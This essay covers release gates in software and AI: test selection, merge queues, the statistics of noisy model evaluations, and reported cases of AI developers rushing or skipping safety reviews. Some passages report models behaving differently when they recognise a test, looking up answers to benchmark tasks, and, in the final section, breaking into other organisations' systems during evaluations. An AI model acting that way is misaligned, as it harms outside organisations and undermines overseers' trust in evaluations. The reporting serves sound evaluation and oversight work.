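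Past failures are also a poor guide to which checks for rare disasters to run. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that failure frequency works well for choosing tests but cannot identify a test that fails for the first time. A check for a rare disaster may never have failed, so a model based on past failures would rank it near the bottom. The simplest solution is to run such checks every time, regardless of the model's ranking.

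### Merge queues

Even with fast tests, developers may have to wait for one another. A merge queue tests each change together with the ones ahead of it and merges it only if the combination passes. This catches changes that pass separately but fail together. But a queue that tested one change at a time, at 15 minutes each, could merge only 96 a day.

*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's SubmitQueue reduces waiting by testing changes before it knows whether the ones ahead of them will pass. Suppose Ana's change is ahead of Ben's. While the system tests Ana's change, it also tests Ben's on top of hers, in case hers passes, and Ben's alone, in case hers fails. Ben's result is then ready whichever way her test goes. The number of these builds doubles with each place in the queue, so a third change needs four and a tenth needs 512. SubmitQueue therefore estimates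 which builds it will need. If Ana's change has a 90% chance of passing, the combined build is nine times as likely to be useful as the build with Ben's alone. Changes that affect unrelated parts of the code don't have to wait for each other.

The earlier version had two weaknesses. It kept cancelling builds when newer ones looked more useful, which affected an estimated 40–65% of builds, and small changes got stuck behind large ones. Uber's engineers had already partly solved the second problem by letting Ben's change go before Ana's if his gave the same result with and without hers. However, the system often didn't run both of Ben's builds in time.

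The new version, which Uber introduced in July 2024, predicts how long builds will take and runs the extra ones only if the small change is likely to finish first. In one of the paper's examples, a 35-minute build arrives at 10:00 and a 15-minute build at 10:01. Given the usual variation in build times, the shorter one has a 99.8% chance of finishing first. The new version also skips builds that it will probably never need.

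| Uber codebase | p95 wait before | p95 wait after | Builds per change before | Builds per change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 33.7 min | 18.6 min | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| iOS | 14.9 min | 9.9 min | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Android | 25.4 min | 17.3 min | 5.4 | 2.0 |

These are averages from a 21-week period, about half of it before the new version. Uber had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. But waits and computing work both fell, and adding machines alone would have shortened the waits without reducing the work. Uber also usefully reported the p95, not just an average.

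In a merge queue, a false alarm can delay other changes too. According to Juloori and colleagues, GitHub's and GitLab's queues assume that earlier changes will pass, so a failure forces the changes behind it to restart. If each of nine changes ahead has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tenth has a 37% chance of restarting at least once. A team with flaky tests should probably fix them before installing a merge queue.

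### Formal approval

Some organisations also require a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves changes) to sign off each release. If the board meets once a week, releases wait an average of three and a half days for it, and one in 20 waits more than six and a half days. If the board has an hour for 40 changes, each gets 90 seconds.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys people who work in software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used these surveys to compare approval processes. Teams that needed approval from outside the team took longer to get changes to users, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes did not fail less often. The book recommends review by a colleague, combined with automated checks.

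The finding on speed is easy to believe, since waiting for a committee takes time. The finding on failures is much weaker evidence that approval doesn't work. Respondents chose to take part and described their own teams, and a survey of this kind can show correlation but not causation. A bank may have set up its approval board because its systems are fragile and it has had bad outages. If its changes now fail as often as those of a company with simpler systems, the board may be preventing quite a few failures.

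A failure rate is also a poor measure of rare disasters, because one leak of customer records hardly changes a percentage made up mostly of short outages. The surveys are a good reason to stop sending routine, reversible changes to a committee, but they don't settle whether a release that could cause irreversible harm should need a second opinion from outside the team.

### Whether a small gate is a weak gate

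A critic could object that keeping the gate small amounts to testing less. A check removed from the gate can no longer stop a fault, and anyone who wants to get rid of an awkward check can use speed as the excuse.

A smaller gate catches fewer bad candidates, so shrinking a gate helps only if people bypass the large one often enough. Suppose a large gate catches 95% of bad candidates and a small one catches 80%, and nobody bypasses the small one. The small gate prevents more bad releases only if people bypass the large one more than about 16% of the time (1 − 0.80/0.95). If they bypass it only 5% of the time, shrinking it would let more bad releases through. People also tend to bypass gates when they are in a hurry, which may be when their changes are riskiest, so the break-even point could be lower than 16%. A team that doesn't know its bypass rate can't tell which gate would prevent more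 bad releases.

The comparison changes if the checks removed from the gate still run later. Google's tests after the merge and Facebook's full run before deployment both catch faults that the faster checks miss, usually before users see them. A small gate still delays the detection of some faults (four more a day at Google), so the team has to be able to undo the damage in the meantime. If it can't, the critic has the better argument, and the check should stay in the gate however long it takes.

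A team can test the objection on its own releases by continuing to run the displaced checks as advisory ones for a few months and counting the real faults they find that the gate misses. If one of those faults is severe, the check that found it should go back into the gate.

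## Why evaluations of AI models are noisy and slow, and what reduces both

Engineers treat a flaky software test as something to repair, but an AI model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next even when everything works, because its output is partly random. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. If chance moves those scores by a few points, a gate that blocks releases over small drops will stop models that are no worse than before.

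### How often chance stops an unchanged model

Suppose a gate compares a release candidate with the current model. Each model answers 200 questions, drawn separately from a large pool, and the gate stops the candidate if its pass rate is more than two percentage points lower. Suppose also that the candidate is an exact copy of the current model, so both have a true pass rate of 90%.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a pass rate p measured on n independent questions, it is

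√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of each score here is about 2.1 points. The gate compares two such scores, so the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2, or 3 points. An identical copy of the model will therefore score more than two points lower about 25% of the time, and the gate will stop it. With 2,000 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.95 points and the gate stops the copy about 2% of the time.

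More questions also help catch real faults. If the candidate really is three points worse, the gate stops it about 62% of the time with 200 questions and 84% with 2,000. The team could instead keep the 200 questions and allow a drop of six points, which would also cut false alarms to about 2%, but a candidate three points worse would then get through five times out of six.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the number of questions. To detect a difference of δ between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a team needs about

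n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one question) / δ²

Using plausible but invented inputs, Miller calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many. He suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation.

Tests with human experts can be far smaller. According to the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 54% to 96%.

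### Asking both models the same questions

A team can reduce the noise without writing new questions. Miller recommends pairing, which means giving the two models being compared the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out.

How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Say the current model always passes 80% of the questions and passes each of the others half the time, which again makes 90%. For an identical copy, the gate with a two-point limit would perform as follows:

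| Questions | Runs of each question | Standard error of the difference | Unchanged model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per model, drawn separately | 1 | 3.0 points | 25% |
| The same 200 for both | 1 | 2.2 points | 19% |
| The same 200 for both | 5 | 1.0 points | 2% |
| 2,000 per model, drawn separately | 1 | 0.95 points | 2% |

Pairing and repeating together reduce noise about as much as using ten times as many questions, and they require half as many answers. Pairing alone would not reduce noise if the model had exactly a 90% chance of answering every question correctly, because all the noise would then come from the sampled answers.

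A real candidate is never an exact copy, though. It will be better at some questions and worse at others, and running the same 200 questions five times won't reveal a weakness in a subject they don't cover. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. A model could still get seven points worse without the team noticing.

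Similar questions also add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A safety test with 20 scenarios, each reworded 50 times, has the same weakness.

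### Randomness in the model's answers

The noise can be large for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

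Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, doesn't remove the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at a temperature of zero.

Miller advises against setting the model's sampling temperature to zero to reduce noise. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a true-or-false question it would otherwise get right 51% of the time is always marked right, and one it would get right 49% of the time is always marked wrong. The answers no longer vary from run to run, but the score depends more on which questions the team chose. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that repeated runs can't remove. The team would also be testing a setting that most users may never use.

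### Graders that change their minds

A program can check whether code runs, but judging whether a long answer about medicines is safe requires reading it. Developers often give this job to another AI model. Its output is also partly random, so it can pass an answer in one run and fail the same answer in the next.

Even random mistakes by a grader can bias a model's score. If a grader gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, a model with a true pass rate of 90% will score about 86%, because the grader will fail more good answers by mistake than it passes bad ones. The problem is much worse for rare faults. If one session in 1,000 contains a real fault and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten flags in eleven are false. Staff will soon learn to ignore such flags, just as developers ignore flaky tests.

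A team can measure how consistent a grader is by having it mark the same 200 transcripts several times and counting how often the verdict changes. Taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.7%, provided the errors are independent.

Repeated votes from an AI grader often share the same errors. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warns AI graders may favour longer answers or models from their own developer. A grader may also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. If a grader makes this mistake, taking three votes usually won't correct it, because all three will usually be wrong. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. This takes experts' time, but unlike repeated votes,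 it would expose a mistake the grader makes consistently.

### Test machines that run out of memory

The resource limits of the computer an agent works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks, under six resource settings, with the same model, tasks and surrounding software each time. Under the strictest setting, the system ended a task the moment it exceeded its recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of machine errors. With no limit, only 0.5% did, and the model's score was six points higher.

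Most of those six points came from the test becoming easier rather than from fixing crashes. Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut machine errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising them further cut errors by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries.

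A team that moves to bigger machines between two releases could therefore mistake a higher score for a better model. On SWE-bench tasks, which need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and ending the task only when it reaches a higher limit, with the two levels close enough that their scores differ by no more than chance. It also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but it hasn't measured this formally.

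A run that ends in a machine error should count as inconclusive, but dropping such runs can distort the result. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the other 23 problems it would have solved. In a test for dangerous capabilities, missing runs matter more if the most demanding tasks are the ones that crash.

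### When noise hides a real fault

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company concluded it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the faults harder to detect from evaluation scores.

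Even if every misdirected request had failed completely, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a 90% score by only 0.7 points. By Miller's formula, reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 27,000 independent questions per version. A test on a separate system would have missed the fault at any sample size, because the requests were misdirected in the live service.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Another of the three faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the company added a test for unexpected characters. A narrow test like this needs far fewer samples than a general score, because a working model almost never fails it.

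### Flawed tests are wrong every time

Larger samples reduce noise but not bias. If a question's answer key is wrong, the result will be wrong however many times the team runs the question.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the full set of 500. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. If nobody can solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, a model without it can score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

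OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions, which must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The broken tests lower a model's score and the leaked answers raise it, so the two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor makes a competing model, but that model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some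 of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet.

How such runs are scored can change a result far more than noise does. If Cursor had counted every looked-up fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max's original score would have been about 32% instead of 87.1%. Repeating the test wouldn't narrow this gap. Somebody has to decide what a looked-up answer shows about the model's abilities, preferably before seeing the results.

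A gate can tolerate some bias if it compares two versions of a model, since both answer the same broken questions, but not if it uses a fixed threshold. When a fixed-threshold gate tests for dangerous capabilities, broken questions make a model look less capable than it is, which leads the gate to miss dangerous capabilities, while leaked answers make the model look more capable and lead to false alarms.

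Models may also behave differently during a test because they recognise it as one. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) obeyed warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, since one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in live use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often they misbehave in live use.

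### Why rare behaviour takes so long to rule out

Some faults, such as a model attacking computers outside its task, are so severe that even a low rate is unacceptable. If a fault occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence, a team needs enough fault-free runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

For an agent test in which each run takes two hours and 100 runs fit on the machines at once, this means:

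| Rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 25 days |

Even after 60 hours of testing without a bad outcome, the model could still misbehave in up to 0.1% of sessions. A single bad outcome raises the number of runs needed to rule out a rate that high from 2,995 to about 4,740, which takes 96 hours. The times in the table also exclude breakdowns and the time people need to read suspicious logs, so an outside tester with four working days would have little time to repeat the test.

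The runs also have to be varied. If the 2,995 runs consist of 30 scenarios with about 100 runs each, the team learns a lot about those 30 scenarios but little about the millions of other situations that users will create.

Searching for a fault can be quicker than waiting for it to appear. OpenAI uses AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour in the model being tested. One success, perhaps within an hour, proves that the fault exists. But such a search gives little indication of how often ordinary users would encounter the fault, and it may find nothing only because it was done badly.

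### Longer conversations take longer to test

Tests that ask a model single questions miss some harms. Anthropic argues in its November 2026 paper that people often get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model may respond well to the first message and badly to the fifth. In one of the paper's examples, as Kumari describes it, a user presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, and the questions look harmful only when read together. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

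Testing a model in conversation with a simulated user is more realistic, but slower and noisier. Each message depends on the answer before it, so ten exchanges have to run one after another, however many machines the team has. The simulated user also behaves differently each time, which adds variation. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system or a group of agents adds many more sources of variance.

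Failing a whole conversation for one bad answer also multiplies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-answer conversations. A person can check the flagged conversations, but this adds to the wait. A sensible compromise might be to run many short tests on every candidate, and a smaller number of long tests on topics where gradual escalation is a known danger.

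Safety precautions can also slow testing. According to Ryan, after incidents of its own, Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team that keeps testing until it gets a good score will usually get one. In the earlier example, a candidate that was three points worse passed the 200-question gate 38% of the time. If the team draws new questions and retests both models after each failure, 76% of such candidates will pass within three attempts.

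A stopping rule fixed before the test prevents this and can also save time. Suppose a team accepts a bad outcome in 1% of sessions, wants to block any model with a rate of 5%, and tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad one. A fixed-length test takes 181 sessions, and the model fails if five or more have bad outcomes. The team can stop at the fifth bad outcome, because the remaining sessions can't change the result. A model with bad outcomes in 20% of its sessions would fail after 25 sessions on average.

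The sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s, lets good candidates finish early too. After each session, the team calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if the rate of bad outcomes were 5% than if it were 1%. The candidate passes when this ratio is low enough and fails when it is high enough. With the limits above, a candidate with no bad outcomes passes after 72 sessions, and each bad outcome adds 39 to the number of clean sessions required. A candidate fails if bad outcomes come too quickly, such as two in the first eight sessions or three in the first 48. A candidate with a true rate of 1% needs about 110 sessions on average instead of 181.

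The saving is mostly in machine time, because if 100 sessions can run at once, 72 take as long as 100. A candidate can, by chance, need more than 181 sessions, so the rule should set a maximum, after which the result is inconclusive. No stopping rule can reduce the 2,995 clean runs needed to exclude a rate of 0.1%; it can only shorten the test when the outcome is bad.

### Choosing fewer questions

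Many questions give a team very little information. If recent models pass a question 99% of the time, the team can already expect the next model to pass it. Exam designers use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate from past results how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

In the simplest version of item response theory, the information in one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model passes. This is 0.25 for a question the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for one it passes 99% of the time, so the harder question gives about 25 times as much information. A team can therefore measure a model's general ability with far fewer questions by choosing ones near the model's level.

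These estimates come from older models, so they can miss new faults. A new model may fail questions that every earlier model passed, and the method would have dropped exactly those questions. Smaller sets are therefore reasonable for tracking general ability but poor for detecting severe faults. Models trained on past failures are poor at selecting software tests for rare disasters for the same reason.

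Broken questions can also look like useful hard ones. OpenAI found its 82 flawed problems among those that a strong model often failed. The team should read the selected questions before relying on them, and occasionally run the full set to check that the short one still gives similar results.

### Testing before training ends

A team can run a 60-hour test on a checkpoint two weeks before the model is finished and find serious problems while there is still time to fix them. The team can also see trends by testing a series of checkpoints. If a model helps with harmful requests in 1%, then 2%, then 4% of cases at successive checkpoints, the team has a warning before there is a release candidate.

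An evaluation result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested, so once training resumes, the team has to judge how much it still tells them about the later model. The result loses most of its value if the later training was meant to change the behaviour the test measured. New tools, different instructions, more working time or weaker safeguards can make it obsolete even without further training. Changes to the servers can too, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed.

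A model doesn't always become more capable during development. According to thezvi, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Testing a stronger version for dangerous capabilities errs on the side of caution, but a team can't assume the earlier version is stronger without testing both.

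A failure at a checkpoint should therefore stand until the team shows that the later version no longer has the fault. The team should also confirm any pass on the final version, and the paired test with 200 questions is a quick way to do it. If the final model and the checkpoint differ by more than chance would explain, the team runs the full set again.

This shortcut doesn't work for rare behaviour. If the checkpoint completed 2,995 clean runs and the final model completes 59, the team has ruled out only rates of 5% or more in the final model. For the most severe faults, the long test has to run on the final version, and the schedule needs to leave 60 hours for it.

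### Reusing results from similar models

Developers sometimes release several versions of one model. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the underlying model's capabilities without safeguards apply to both products, but a test of whether users can get dangerous help from Fable is weak evidence about Mythos, because the result depends on the safeguards.

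Results from a previous generation are harder to reuse. If a new model completes 300 clean runs, the team has excluded a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Adding 2,695 clean runs from the old model would bring the total to 2,995, but that total excludes a rate of 0.1% only if both models misbehave equally often, which the test was supposed to determine.

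## What happened to safety reviews at AI developers under launch deadlines

AI developers often fix a launch date before they have the results of their safety tests, and sometimes before they have a finished model to test. If the model arrives late, the tests have to fit into the time left. In several known cases since 2022, somebody at a large developer or its partner skipped, shortened or tried to avoid a review. Most of the details come from former employees, anonymous staff and witnesses in a lawsuit, who usually knew more about what happened than about why. Very few of these sources mention a gate that was slow or often wrong.

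### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review models before release, had not cleared it. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

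Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the model in India was not GPT-4. It confirmed that the model was GPT-4 only after The New Yorker published its investigation.

Microsoft may have started without the safety board's approval simply because it had the model and a search engine to put it in. Nobody in these accounts complains that the board was slow or raised false alarms. The review depended on a promise between the two companies. To enforce it, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model from Microsoft until the board decided, which their commercial agreement may not have allowed.

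The bypass may not have been very dangerous. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model did not present a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because she wanted the company to have reliable processes once models became more powerful. Her worry is reasonable, because people who see a bypass do no visible harm may conclude that the review was unnecessary, and the next model may be more dangerous.

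### Testimony about skipped reviews

Campbell was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified there by video. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. Murati sent the model to the board anyway.

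McCauley testified about three variants of a model that had supposedly all gone through review. Only one had.

The witnesses and parties have interests of their own. Musk owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and Murati now runs another AI company. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Murati's claim about a specific model. She testified under oath, and her claim is precise enough that OpenAI's lawyers could have contradicted it if they had evidence.

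Neither account gives a motive, so neither case can be counted as a reaction to a slow or unreliable gate. In both, people at the top of the company relied on somebody's word that a review had taken place or wasn't needed. A release system that blocks deployment without the board's recorded approval would not depend on such statements. It would not have prevented the deployment in India, which Microsoft controlled.

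### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a much clearer case of deadline pressure. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then completed the required evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush so the model could launch on time, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

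OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests. But he conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

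He also described how the team prepared. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

These details suggest that the gate was not especially slow, since a week is short for tests that include human evaluators. The problem was that the tests came last, so every earlier delay reduced the time left for them. Suppose a company plans a 26-week project and reserves the last four weeks for testing. If training runs three weeks late and the launch date stays fixed, a delay equal to 12% of the project removes 75% of the testing time. Faster tests would help a little, but agreeing to move the launch whenever the model is late would help more.

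OpenAI had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Such a plan makes a failed test much easier to accept. Executives who get a bad result on the Friday before a Monday launch can still hold the event and release a slightly worse model, rather than having to choose between cancelling the event and ignoring the test.

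A fallback that is an earlier version of the same model may well have the same fault, in which case a failure would rule out both. The plan also works only if somebody recognises the alarming result in time, which is harder when reviewers have been told to expect only a short look at the model.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and there is no public evidence that a longer test would have changed the decision. They complained that the company treated the tests as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

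### Days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

This reply is plausible for automated tests, since a 60-hour test takes six hours on ten times as many machines and gives an equally good result. Expert testing doesn't speed up in the same way, because someone trying to find out whether a model can help with an unfamiliar kind of attack needs time to have ideas, try them and follow up odd results. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, a few days of testing would have missed them.

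The comparison with GPT-4 is also a bit unfair. OpenAI spent the six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it, so the release was not simply waiting for a review to finish. Those months were not a model of good practice either, because Microsoft probably ran its test in India during them.

OpenAI's explanation and the testers' complaint could both be correct, if automation sped up the standard tests and a crowded release schedule cut the time for everything else. Total duration is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish what its testers did in each case, including the number of runs, the hours of expert work and the faults found late.

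Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. The company described the early release as experimental and said that it had tested the model. The known failure is late publication, which left outsiders unable to check the tests while people were already using the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't belong in the lists of skipped safety tests where it often appears, because late publication is not evidence that Google shortened or bypassed its tests.

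### Was OpenAI's trust-and-safety team too slow?

In 2023, The Information is said to have reported that developers at OpenAI found the trust-and-safety team's vetting of products too slow, shortly before the company broke up the team. If true, this would be a direct example of a company removing a review because of the delay it caused.

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team, stepped down in July 2023. *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reports that OpenAI seemed to have quietly given up a months-long search for his successor. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (Techyes, 2023), a short summary of The Information's reporting, lists three teams that took over: Safety Systems for the safe deployment of models, Superalignment for future systems smarter than people, and Preparedness for safety assessments.

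The complaint about slow vetting is much less certain, though worth following up. Techyes gives the departure and the failed search as background to the change and doesn't mention slowness. The claim seems to go back to one outlet, and it includes no waiting times, named developers or example of a product that the team held up. OpenAI also created new safety teams at the same time, so even a confirmed complaint wouldn't show that it had removed a gate just to save time.

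### What outside testers have to work with

Developers also invite outside organisations to test models before release, and these testers have little say over the schedule. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), several testers said that some of them now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Many have to share a single connection with other testers, and it accepts too few requests for them to finish a large evaluation.

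Testers who share a request limit can complete far fewer runs than the length of the test period suggests. In an invented example, suppose the connection accepts 100 requests a minute and an agent needs 200 requests to complete one task. A tester with sole access could do the 2,995 clean runs that rule out a fault rate of 0.1% in about 100 hours. If four organisations share the connection equally, each needs nearly 17 days. In five days of testing around the clock, each could finish about 900 runs, which rules out only rates above roughly 0.33%. A developer could check the real numbers in a minute and raise the limit without delaying its launch.

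Good tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

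Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, says the short windows and limited access both arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who asks for more time or publishes an awkward finding may not get the next model. Outside tests are usually advisory, so restricting them does not strictly bypass a gate. But when a developer cites outside testing as a reason for confidence, readers need to know how long the testers had.

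The pressure on safety reviews will probably grow. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate measures progress, not how often models are released, but if important new capabilities arrive twice as often and each takes as long to test as before, testers will have twice as much work.

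### Harm before the launch

The newest models can do a lot of damage before the public has them, so a safety gate on launch day can come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with bad aims to cause harm during training or internal tests.

In 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents:

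| Developer | What the model did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into the AI company Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs |
| Meta | Broke into another company during a test by the security firm Irregular, after a wrong setting gave it internet access | Meta disclosed it in August |
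| Google | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords or finding them in public files | Google disclosed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

In all four cases the model was being evaluated, and Axios reports that the OpenAI incident happened during safety testing. Most of these tests were the kind that release gates rely on. Giving testers more time before launch would therefore not have prevented the harm, and more runs on a poorly isolated test machine could have increased it. A check before the evaluation started would have helped, for example confirming that the machine had no route to the internet.

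The Anthropic figure also shows how rare such events can be. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. The rate among runs with internet access must have been much higher, since a model in a properly sealed environment can't break into anything. At the overall rate, a team would need around 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a break-in. No launch schedule leaves room for that many careful tests of each release candidate, so developers need barriers that work even when the tests have missed something.

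Holding a model back from the public can also leave the risk inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that one option under discussion is to use future models only internally. Some employees fear that executives will put profits before safety. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but Anthropic accepted the main point in its official reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

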